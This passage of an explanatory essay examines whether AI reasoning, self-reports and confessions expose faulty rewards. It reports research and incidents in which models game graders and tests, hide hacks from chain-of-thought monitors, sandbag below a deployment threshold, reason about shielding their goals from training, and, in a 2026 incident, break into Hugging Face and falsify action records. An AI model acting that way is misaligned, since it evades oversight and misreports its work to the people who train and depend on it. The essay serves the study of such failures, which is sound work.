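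Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. A model could reach its answer through the same distorted argument it writes down, in which case its chain of thought would be both faithful and motivated. Checking that reasoning is faithful therefore doesn't establish that it supports the right goal.

Their main set-up made rationalisation easier, because the prompt asked the model for the answer it believed correct before asking it to work through the constitution. Compliance was higher when the prompt simply told the model to follow the constitution, but it still usually fell over training. The measurements also depend on another language model, which rated how genuine the reasoning was on a five-point scale. One of the researchers checked 50 of these ratings and gave the same score in 27 cases and a score within one point in 46.

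That experiment put the constitution in the prompt. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, instead trained a constitution into the model before training the model to break its rules. They started with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and taught it five rules, two of which were to avoid harm and never to game an evaluation. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems.

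Without the constitution, the share of these requests that got a harmful answer rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. With it, the share reached 60% in the same time, and after 120 steps the two models were about level. The rules only slowed the learning, and this small benefit didn't come specifically from the rule against harm, because a version trained without that rule learned about as slowly.

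The reasoning differed much more than the behaviour. For the models with a constitution, 92% of harmful answers followed an argument that their rules did not apply, for instance because a homemade blade was only a small weapon. For the model without one, the figure was 34%, and its reasoning often treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem.

Learning the rules therefore made the conflict between the reward and the designer's wishes easier to see. The model learned the rules separately from the faulty reward, so they provide independent evidence. If a model argues a rule away, that is a clue that the reward favors breaking the rule. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that developers monitor training for such arguments. This might not help with every kind of hack. When the researchers rewarded cheating on programming tasks instead, monitors caught fewer of the cheats by models with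 a constitution, apparently because these models cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to spot.

### Reciting the intended goal

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses the term "implicit reward hacking" for cases where a model's plausible reasoning hides how it exploited the reward. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt compared models trained on true and misspecified rewards to measure how much a reader can learn from their reasoning. They used three tasks and three open-weight models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. The two copies of each model, one trained on each reward, received the same prompts, so a reader could not tell from a prompt which reward the model had trained on.

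| Task | The true reward favours | The misspecified reward favours | Hack rate after training on the true reward | Hack rate after training on the misspecified reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write within a word limit | Answers within the limit | Answers over the limit | 0 | 1.00 |
| Judge two responses that people like equally | Equal scores | A score of 0.9 for the response written by Google's Gemini | 0 | 0.98 |
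| Write a program | Passing all ten tests | Passing at least one test and failing at least one | 0.14 | 0.62 |

Across all tasks, the hack rate averaged over the three models was 0.05 after training on the true reward and 0.87 after training on the misspecified one.

Another language model, the monitor, then read the prompt, the reasoning and a statement of the intended objective, but not the answer. It had to decide whether the model was pursuing that objective, and it flagged only 18% of the hacking answers.

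In the word-limit task, the prompt limited gpt-oss-20b to 909 words and the other two models to 1,472 and 1,351. Yan and Hewitt set each limit so that nine in ten of the model's ordinary responses already met it, which made it easy to obey. After training on the misspecified reward, the models wrote answers up to three times the permitted length, though their reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit. The monitor checked this reasoning and passed the answers because the reasoning matched the intended objective.

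Anyone could have caught these hacks by counting the words. The experiment tests whether the reasoning reveals them, which matters more when the answer is hard to check.

If a monitor flags 18% of hacks and never raises a false alarm, then when it does not flag anything, an estimated 20% probability of a hack falls only to about 17%.

Yan and Hewitt summarise the monitor's performance with two scores between 0 and 1. The intervention score measures how well the reasoning reveals that a particular answer will be a hack. It multiplies the share of hacks that the monitor flags by the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone. (The calculation adjusts for hacks that would have happened anyway, such as a failed attempt at a hard programming problem. It also takes a geometric mean of the results for the two copies of the model when counting the answers left alone.)

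The reward-intent score measures how well the reasoning reveals which reward the model was trained on. It multiplies the share of the misspecified-reward model's answers that the monitor flags by the share of the true-reward model's answers that it does not flag. When a model trained on the misspecified reward tries to hack and fails, flagging that attempt raises the reward-intent score but lowers the intervention score.

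The average scores were 0.13 for intervention and 0.17 for reward intent. A monitor that flagged answers by coin toss would score about 0.25 on either measure, since it would flag half the bad answers and leave half the good ones alone. The real monitor scored lower mainly because it missed hacks, but it was still more informative than a coin toss because it wrongly flagged few good answers, so a flag was evidence of a bad one.

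#### What the monitor missed

In the word-limit task, a chain of thought could cause a hack without describing it as one. Yan and Hewitt had the original models, which had never trained on the wrong reward, write answers from the hacking models' chains of thought. These answers exceeded the limit between 85% and 93% of the time. The reasoning often listed so many topics that covering them all took too many words.

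On the judging task, the reasoning rarely mentioned any preference for Gemini. On the programming task, the results depended on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. In some runs the two gpt-oss models drafted the program in their reasoning, which the monitor could check for mistakes. In others their reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", so the monitor had nothing to check.

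Replacing the GPT-4.1 mini monitor with the newer, stronger GPT-5.6 Luna helped a little, raising the average intervention score from 0.04 to 0.13 and the average reward-intent score from 0.05 to 0.17. The gains came from the word-limit and programming tasks, where a more careful monitor could notice that a plan covered too many topics or that a draft contained a bug. On the judging task, the stronger monitor caught no more hacks, because the reasoning contained too little evidence of them.

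In all three tasks the prompt contradicted the reward. A designer who forgets the vase doesn't mention it in the instructions either, so Yan and Hewitt repeated the word-limit experiment without stating a limit in the prompt. The average intervention score hardly changed, from 0.21 to 0.19, and the reward-intent score fell from 0.32 to 0.23. Both scores rose for gpt-oss-120b because its reasoning contained longer lists of topics, which the monitor treated as a sign of a long answer. The monitor can therefore fail even when the prompt doesn't contradict the reward. Its performance depends on whether the reasoning happens to contain something that predicts the rewarded behaviour.

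*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) offers a possible reason why models recite their instructions. It finds that training on outcomes can make reasoning easier to monitor, though the effect depends strongly on the training data. The gains are associated with models attending more closely to the prompt, not with their answers depending more on the reasoning. A model that attends closely to a prompt with a word limit will probably write about the word limit, regardless of how its answers were rewarded in training.

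### When the reasoning admits the hack

Reasoning can also describe a hack plainly. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems with a faulty set of automatic tests. The models saw only the problem, and nobody told them about the faults. One trick that worked was to return an object that compares as equal to anything, so it passed when the test compared it with the correct answer.

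The researchers tracked what their main model, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder, wrote about a fixed set of hacked solutions during training. At step 40, it argued in 82% of cases that the solution was correct and acknowledged in 11% that it was wrong. By step 200, those figures were 14% and 74%. In one example from late in training, the model wrote that its code did not solve the problem, that the tests would accept it anyway, and that it would submit it.

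Someone who wanted working programs would learn from the agent's reasoning that the tests accept a wrong answer. The reward contains no information about this flaw, since it is the same for a solution and a successful trick. The model could recognise the flaw because it understood the programming problem. This is the exception for models that have information their reward lacks, and in this experiment training on a faulty reward strengthened this exception.

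Beigi and colleagues also showed the model a solution and asked it directly whether the solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how. About a third of the exploits the model recognised in its answers did not appear in its chain of thought.

The model's answers to direct questions also predicted later hacking. Among versions of the model that hacked less than 5% of the time, those that rarely recognised the gap hacked 5% of the time twenty steps later, while those that often recognised it hacked 37% of the time. When the researchers replaced the faulty tests with a complete set partway through training, hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the model recognised the gap about as often as before. When they brought the faulty tests back, frequent hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. This model's correct behaviour under a good reward was therefore a poor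 predictor of its behaviour under a bad one.

These results are not directly comparable with Yan and Hewitt's, because Beigi and colleagues classified what a model wrote about known hacks, while Yan and Hewitt measured how often a monitor could recognise a hack from reasoning alone. The tasks may also explain much of the difference. A model has to work out how to build an object that equals everything, and is likely to do so in its reasoning, but it can write too many words or prefer Gemini without explicitly planning to. If so, reasoning will be more useful for finding elaborate hacks than simple biases, but nobody has tested this with both kinds of hack in one experiment.

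### Rewarding the reasoning itself

A reward on answers leaves much of the reasoning unconstrained, so a developer could reward the reasoning too. Yu and colleagues added a bonus either for reasoning that influenced the answer or for reasoning from which another model could work out the answer. Each bonus generally improved the reasoning on both measures, and accuracy stayed about the same. The model could have earned the bonus by copying the question into its reasoning, but the improvement remained after they removed such copies.

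In these puzzles the reward for the answer was correct, so clear reasoning and a high score went together. The bonus for influential reasoning might do much less to reveal a wrong reward. Listing thirty topics in the reasoning does lead to an overlong answer, so the model could earn the bonus without mentioning the length limit it was about to break.

Penalising a model for expressing bad intentions in its reasoning can teach it to hide the behaviour. Yan and Hewitt therefore looked for a method that gets the model to state what its reward favours and doesn't require knowing in advance what is wrong with that reward.

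### Describing the reward from its records

Their method, reward description training, begins with an ordinary training run on the reward that may be faulty. Every ten steps, the developer samples answers to 50 prompts not used in training and stores them with their scores. After the run, the developer picks the five prompts whose answers varied most in score, since these are the most informative about what the reward favours. A second language model reads a selection of the answers and scores and writes eight candidate descriptions of the reward. Its instructions include the stated intent of the task and a warning that the reward may not match it.

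The developer puts each candidate description in the original model's prompt and keeps the one that raises the model's reward the most. For one word-limit reward, the chosen description, that answers score highly when they exceed 1,351 words, was exactly right.

The developer then starts a new training run from the original model. For each prompt, the model generates half of its responses with the description added to the prompt, so the reasoning in those responses tends to mention it. The training step adjusts the model as if the description had not been there, which teaches the model to state it in response to an ordinary prompt. The other half of the responses are generated without the description, for comparison. In early trials, every response was generated with the description and nearly every chain of thought mentioned it, so the scores did not favor mentioning it over leaving it out.

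After this training, the monitor flagged 85% of hacking answers, up from 18%. A model in the programming task now wrote in its reasoning that it needed to produce a buggy solution. The average hack rate fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.79. The averages for each task were:

| Task | Intervention score before | Intervention score after | Reward-intent score before | Reward-intent score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
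| Word limit | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Judging | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Programming | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.82 |

On the word-limit task, one model, gpt-oss-120b, exceeded the limit every time before description training and 45% of the time afterward. Its intervention score fell from 0.23 to 0.17, even though it kept to the limit more often.

The monitor also raised more false alarms, though some were false only by the scoring rule. If a model's reasoning included a plan to write a buggy program and the program then failed every test, the answer earned nothing from the misspecified reward. It therefore did not count as a hack, even though the monitor had interpreted the reasoning correctly.

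Other alarms concerned models trained on the true reward, above all in the judging task. The description of that reward was roughly that equal scores earn the most, regardless of the quality of the responses. Given that the model was supposed to judge fairly, the monitor flagged this. Yan and Hewitt count the alarm as an error, because people had liked both responses equally in every pair used in the experiment. But a model that learns to call every pair a tie is a poor judge, so the monitor may have detected a weakness in the reward that the experiment treats as correct.

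Some descriptions were wrong. According to one, the true programming reward favoured code in the style of a reference solution and might reject valid alternatives, but the reward only ran ten tests. A developer who believed that description would look for a fault that didn't exist.

The description comes from the reward records, not from the agent's account of its actions. Someone with the records could compare the description with the intended objective without a second training run. The second run lets the monitor flag individual answers, but it adds no information about what the reward should be. Like the vase's owner, the monitor can detect a problem only because it already has information about the intended objective.

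The method would also work less well in the vase example. All three misspecified rewards in the experiment favour the violation, so the violation separates high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. The robot's reward doesn't depend on the vase. A model that read the robot's routes and scores would probably conclude that the reward favours short routes and discourages crossing the carpet, which is accurate but doesn't mention the vase. The description might mention that routes past vases score well if vases happened to stand on most of the short routes, but if they stood on long and short routes alike, the model would have no reason to mention them.

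## What frontier models disclose about their own conduct

Researchers who plant a fault in a reward know what a revealing chain of thought would look like, but a company that trains a large model on many tasks doesn't know which of its graders are faulty. What the model writes about its own conduct might help the company identify them. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators published several observations of such writing, which differ in whether the writing pointed to a fault in an objective and in who had to recognise it as a fault.

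### A penalty that reached the reasoning

The clearest measurement comes from a small Google training run that fed into no product. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the run, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

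A developer who tracked only the wording would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start, and the 26% rise means it took 126 in an equal batch at the end, then the silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while the openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80. On those assumptions, most of the 61% drop came from the model using fewer telltale words when it discussed a shortcut.

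Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

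The objective in this run had two faults. It rewarded the model for taking some shortcuts and for not mentioning them. Early in training, the model's reasoning disclosed most of the shortcuts, and Google's researchers could recognise them as faults because they had their own idea of a proper solution. They found the effect of the penalty by comparing the reasoning with the solutions, and one run with another. Someone who saw only the chains of thought from late in training would have had less reason to suspect either fault.

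### What the agents in the July incident were after

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each agent was assigned to retrieve a secret string, the flag, by exploiting a particular vulnerability in a target program. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the agents' motives. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chains of thought and to more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged on a message board they had created.

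METR found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to get the answers. Many of their tasks were impossible by mistake, because the vulnerability they had to use could not be exploited. Within hours the agents found a way to compute the flag for any task without exploiting anything, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face hoping to find records of how it worked.

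The agents were trying to get around a check that OpenAI had never set up. The actual scorer would have accepted the computed flag. The agents therefore assumed that the scorer's standard was much closer to the intended objective than it really was, and they treated that standard as an obstacle. A reader of their reasoning would have learned correctly what they were trying to do but formed a false idea of the reward.

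The reasoning did expose the impossible tasks, which the agents recognised during the test and told one another about. METR later classed these tasks as broken. The investigators discovered that a check was missing by learning how OpenAI had configured the test. No agent's reasoning could have revealed this, because the agents were wrong about the configuration.

In their chains of thought, agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought the research into cheating would be widely useful, and because they were inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

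At least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts METR examined showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified actions. The agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript would have seen that too. METR isn't sure why, but suggests, among other possibilities, that the agents may have learned that scorers don't look at chains of thought, because OpenAI tries not to train on them. That would fit with Google's run, in which a grader did look at the reasoning and it became less open. METR's findings come with a caution, because the investigators had far too much text to read themselves and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

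### Reasoning about training

A model may also write about the training process itself. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research, describes this behavior in a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In transcripts of standard tests, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. For example, it reasoned that if it took a misaligned action now, training could reinforce that action and make similar ones more likely later. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the test environments did not mention training.

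The model was in effect considering whether a reward might reinforce something its developers didn't want. But it didn't identify a particular reward that did so, and Højmark and Newman took the reasoning as a warning about the model. In their examples, GLM-5.3 appears to think that the goals it is protecting are the ones its developers intended. A model with bad goals could reason in the same way and behave well in training so that training doesn't change those goals. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit developed from elaborate reasoning about how to earn reward.

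This kind of reasoning makes behaviour in training harder to interpret. Suppose a grader rewards breaking vases, and a model leaves them intact so that training won't teach it to break them. The developer sees a model that behaves well and has no reason to inspect the grader, since the fault would show only in the model's reasoning.

A model in training could also reason this way about a particular grader. For example, it might believe one answer is right but think the grader expects another. It might reason that a low score for an honest answer would make honest answers less likely in future, so giving the expected answer would keep its honesty from being trained away. It might then seem to dismiss this thought but give the expected answer anyway.

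Either the model is right about the answer and its reasoning has exposed a grader that rewards a false one, or the model is wrong and the grader is fine. The reasoning can't show which is true, so somebody has to work out the correct answer independently. It also doesn't show why the model answers as it does, because the written argument reaches a different conclusion from the answer the model gives.

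The observations from Google, METR and Apollo all depend on models writing down their reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. These findings suggest that written reasoning will expose fewer faults in models' objectives as models improve, although they don't identify any such fault themselves. The institute thinks that other methods cannot yet fully replace written reasoning.

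### Asking about the user's intention

Evaluators can also ask the model directly. The best-known attempt is the strongest counterexample to the claim that an agent's account of its conduct can't expose a wrong objective.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of o3, then a leading model from OpenAI. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation on a graphics chip, and the scorer compared the program's output with a precomputed correct answer. o3's program searched the computer's memory for that answer and returned it. The program also interfered with the scorer's timing, so that it seemed to run almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

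An agent that had just exploited a faulty scorer correctly reported that its conduct was not what the user wanted, even though the scorer would have rated that conduct very highly. A developer who hadn't noticed the fault could have learned about it from that report.

o3 could answer "no" because the question referred to a standard other than the score. If METR had asked why o3 chose this program, "it gets the best score" would have been a faithful explanation within the objective. The "no" drew instead on the instructions and on what o3 had learned from human writing, so it counts as outside evidence. METR contrasts o3 with an older agent that learned the boat-racing game CoastRunners. That agent could not have known that it was exploiting the score, because it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played. The vase robot is in the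 same position, so asking it about the owner's wishes would be pointless.

The narrow thesis therefore still holds, but it matters less in practice for a system that knows a lot about what people want, because users can get evidence from outside its objective by asking it.

How much users learn from o3's answer depends partly on what it would say about honest work, and METR doesn't report asking the same question after honest runs. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that a solution is a hack, and o3 then answers "no". If o3 also says "no" about one in ten honest solutions, the user's estimate should rise to about 71%. If it says "no" about nine in ten, the estimate should rise only to about 22%.

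A "yes" from o3 doesn't rule out reward hacking, because on some other tasks it had hacked and consistently judged that its actions were in line with the user's intentions. People can also find such cases hard to classify. In one task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers to a programming contest because it mistakenly believed somebody had supplied them. METR counted this as reward hacking but wasn't certain that trying to read nonexistent answers is cheating.

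### Knowing the intention and acting against it

METR added instructions to the prompt of another task, telling o3 to solve it in the intended way or not to cheat. These had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to hack in a majority of runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 attempts. METR concedes that the scenario was contrived and that o3 may not have believed the stakes were real.

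A model can thus represent the intended objective accurately and still act on a different one. Its representation of $R^*$ makes its reports useful, but training on $R$ still shapes its behavior. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, so its conduct there reflects behavior that earlier training had rewarded. The accuracy of a model's reports also depends on the question. Models that METR tested would deny in general terms that they would ever do anything like reward hacking, but they gave accurate answers when asked about a particular plan that was already written out.

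In 2025 models were usually just as frank in their reasoning. OpenAI ran a classifier designed by METR over 2,752 earlier queries to o3 and returned the 15 that scored highest, plus 10 picked at random from the rest. METR's staff read the flagged chains of thought and confirmed that o3 discussed reward hacking in them, much as it had in its visible output. METR warned that penalising whatever a monitor catches would encourage models to hack in ways the monitor misses, and suggested repairing the scoring function instead. Google's run is an example of what METR warned about, although the penalty there was accidental.

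Later work found that the gap between knowing and acting remains but varies enormously between models. The US standards agency NIST describes experiments by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who built impossible versions of common benchmarks so that models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable ones generally cheated more. By December 2026, capability no longer predicted cheating well. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests in which the safety company Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of them and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

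One of Gray Swan's examples resembles the broken vase. An agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

A low rate of hacking doesn't guarantee that a model will disclose its remaining hacks honestly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in environments designed to tempt models into cheating. It cheated in about 10% of runs overall, against about 30% for the next best model. In one environment, its rate fell from 34% to 7% after peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 apparently recognised which conduct the testers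 would object to, but acted on this mostly when it was told that they were measuring.

Fable 5.2's descriptions of its own solutions nearly led peralice to dismiss as false alarms runs that the automatic grader had correctly marked as cheating. The code showed that the model had used slightly different numbers from the ones it claimed, and the difference was large enough to change what the solution did. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but it is a reason not to treat o3's ten frank answers as typical of later models.

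### A second output that earns reward for honesty

OpenAI's o3 received no reward for answering METR's question truthfully. OpenAI has since tried to train models to give such answers by rewarding them for it. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the method, and *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind it and adds some results.

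The model first answers the user as usual. It is then instructed to write a report on that answer, called a confession. In the confession, the model lists all the instructions, constraints and objectives the answer should have met, including ones the user only implied. It assesses whether the answer met each one and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. The score changes only how the model writes confessions and has no effect on the reward for the answer.

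Suppose the model cheats on a programming test, passes, and receives the full reward for its answer. If it then admits this in the confession, it keeps that reward and receives another for the admission. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line on which a wrongdoer can turn himself in and keep the proceeds. In the accident at Google, by contrast, mentioning a shortcut reduced the model's reward.

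OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. As OpenAI words it, that is a share of all cases, not just those in which the model misbehaved. If the model misbehaved in 22% of cases, it would have failed to confess one time in five.

#### The word-count experiment

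One experiment deliberately used a weak judge, a language model that was bad at counting, for tasks that limited the number of words in each sentence. One task asked for a letter from a famous chef who tries a new sport, alternating between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model being trained learned to exploit the judge by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whether or not they had that many words. The judge got steadily worse at detecting broken limits, so the model's apparent success rose while its true success fell.

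The same weak judge that the model had deceived also scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate as training went on. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had broken the limits. In its confession about the chef's letter, it reported that it had failed to alternate the sentence lengths and that its first sentence did not appear to have 12 words despite the label.

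Barak and colleagues explain this by comparing which strategy earns more reward in the answer and in the confession. On a hard programming problem, the model might have a 10% chance of writing a solution that passes honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so training favours tricking the grader. Suppose the model could also trick the judge of confessions half the time by claiming that its work was clean. An honest confession earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time, which is much easier to achieve than solving the problem. A model that has cheated can point to the line of code that does it, so the judge only has to check that one claim, whereas grading the original answer meant looking for every possible fault. Even a judge that can't reliably count a whole letter may be able to check one sentence that the confession singles out.

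This argument is convincing for blatant cheating, but with subtle faults, silence can earn more reward than honesty. Suppose a fault is so well hidden that the judge accepts a clean report 99% of the time, and so complicated that the judge misunderstands an honest account of it 5% of the time. Silence then earns the reward 99% of the time and honesty 95%, so training would favour silence. Barak and colleagues themselves expect confession to be easiest where the misconduct is egregious and intentional.

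They also compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state that the misbehaviour had caused it to fail an objective, where previously it might only have expressed uncertainty. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, in which the prompt included a warning that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it did so to stay below the threshold. These confessions left out the model's goal, which is what someone looking for a wrong objective most needs to know.

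### When the instructions are at fault

In the word-count experiment, the user's instruction was clear, but the judge was faulty because it rewarded answers for appearing to follow it. The model's confession exposed this misspecified reward by comparing the answer with the instruction. A developer could systematically search the training records for answers that received both a high score and a confession of failure. Each such answer suggests that a grader rewards something the instructions forbid. The developer needn't know the true result of each task beforehand, because confession training works without such labels.

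The method is less able to expose a misspecified objective if the instructions share the fault. For example, a language model might plan the vase robot's route under instructions to get the boxes across the room quickly and, where possible, to spare the carpet. It chooses the short route, and the robot breaks the vase. An honest confession would list speed and the carpet as the objectives, report that it met the first, and explain that it crossed the carpet to save two steps. This confession would be true but leave out the broken vase, and a judge using the same instructions would still give it full marks for completeness.

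The request for implied objectives could produce a better result. The model might add that the robot should not damage anything in the house, and a language-model judge would probably agree that this belongs on the list. General knowledge about people would then supply the missing objective, as it did when o3 judged its own program, but it cannot supply a wish specific to one household. If the resident's father sleeps in a chair beside the short route and nobody has told the model that he wakes easily, the model has no relevant objective to compare its conduct with, so it has no violation to confess.

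OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, because either the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Rewarding honesty can make a model report the breaches it recognises, but it gives the model no information about what the user meant.

Barak and colleagues write that, because a confession has a fixed form, a model may honestly answer everything the developers ask and still leave out what they did not know to ask about. They think a chain of thought is more likely to bring up such things, since the model writes it for its own use and in no fixed form. In preliminary tests, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning, although confessions sometimes improved monitoring. Many of those tests measured whether a hint or a bias had influenced the answer, which confessions are not designed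 to report.

They regard the two as complementary. Confessions worked even for answers the model produced without any chain of thought, so they might remain useful if visible reasoning becomes rarer. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal misconduct but do not prevent it.

Developers could also ask the model what its instructions left out. The model could then mention the vase even if it had followed every instruction. But to score the answer, the judge would need an independent account of what the instructions should have included, and in the sleeping father example, only someone in the house could provide that.

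## How wrong objectives were found in practice

In the best-documented cases of a wrong objective, the evidence came from people who watched a boat go in circles, from hospital records, and from users' complaints. The published accounts don't attribute any of these discoveries to an explanation of the system's choices, but they also don't mention anyone asking for one. They describe each reward in enough detail to work out what such an explanation would have contained.

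### A boat that never finished its race

Players of the boat-racing game CoastRunners understand the aim as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that an agent the company trained on the score found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The agent's boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average the agent scored 20% more than human players.

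On a scale where a typical human score is 100, a correct explanation within the objective would have been that the lagoon was worth about 120 and finishing the course about 100. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that made going in circles the best policy, so the agent had learned its task well. A reward decomposition chart would have had a tall bar for targets and no bar for finishing.

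OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. Someone who saw only the benchmark result would have concluded that the agent raced better than people do. The fault was obvious to anyone who watched the boat and knew what a race is. A designer could also have noticed from the comparison of 120 with 100 that the boat wasn't finishing, but it was easier to see this by watching.

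OpenAI's post doesn't record how long it took anyone to notice the problem, but its two writers were looking for problems of this kind. One of them, Dario Amodei, told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that the platform they used for such games was exciting as a test bed for studying safety. One idea was to train an agent on one racing game and see how it behaved badly in another. A team that only wanted benchmark results might have recorded the score without examining the agent's behavior.

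All the remedies OpenAI suggested would bring in outside evidence. The agent could learn from recordings of human players or from people's ratings of its attempts. It could also train on many similar games and infer that the point of a race is usually to finish. OpenAI warned that this inference could go wrong too. An agent that has played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road may conclude that doing so is never very serious.

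### A hand between the camera and the ball

Six months later OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train agents without a hand-written reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, defines the goal through the choices of people who need not be experts. A person sees two short clips of the agent and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. The system fits a reward function to these choices, trains the agent on it, and shows the person further pairs for which its prediction is least certain. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour to make, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of experience. The simulated claw that fooled its human evaluators, which Ngo and colleagues recount, comes from the same work.

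The stated reward for the claw was a prediction of what people would approve of. When the claw hovered in front of the ball, an explanation within that objective would have been that people prefer clips like this one, which was true. For the Atari games, OpenAI displayed a bar beside each frame to show how much approval the agent expected. The same bar would have been high for the hovering claw.

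The evaluators knew what they wanted, and the reward came from their own judgements, but they didn't know how far the claw was from the ball. Asking the resident of the house to watch the vase robot through a camera would fail in the same way if the resident's camera view didn't include the vase.

The developers had access to a side view and to the simulator's record of positions, either of which would have shown whether the claw was holding the ball. OpenAI's post doesn't record which of them noticed the problem, or when. The developers solved it by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

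Lin and colleagues' method reports the agent's predictions about features that people choose. It might have revealed the trick if one of those features had been the distance between the claw and the ball, but a developer who thought to include that feature would probably already have suspected something.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

The algorithm that used medical spending as a proxy for medical need did nothing that looked odd, unlike the boat and the claw, which looked absurd once somebody saw them from the right angle. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so an algorithm ranks the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms,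 using data from a large academic hospital to compare 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients.

This algorithm learned to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year. It is not an agent that learns by trial and error, so this prediction target is the counterpart of the stated reward. The algorithm's inputs were insurance claims from the year before, including age, sex, diagnoses, medication and past costs, but not race. Patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, the system prompted their doctors to consider the programme.

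#### An accurate explanation of the wrong quantity

An explanation within the objective would split a patient's predicted cost into contributions from the inputs, as SHAP did for the loan applicant. Here are two invented patients with the same score:

| Contribution to predicted cost | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Average patient | $7,600 | $7,600 |
| Last year's bills | +$17,000 | +$11,400 |
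| Diagnoses | +$8,000 | +$13,600 |
| Medication | +$2,400 | +$2,400 |
| Predicted cost | $35,000 | $35,000 |

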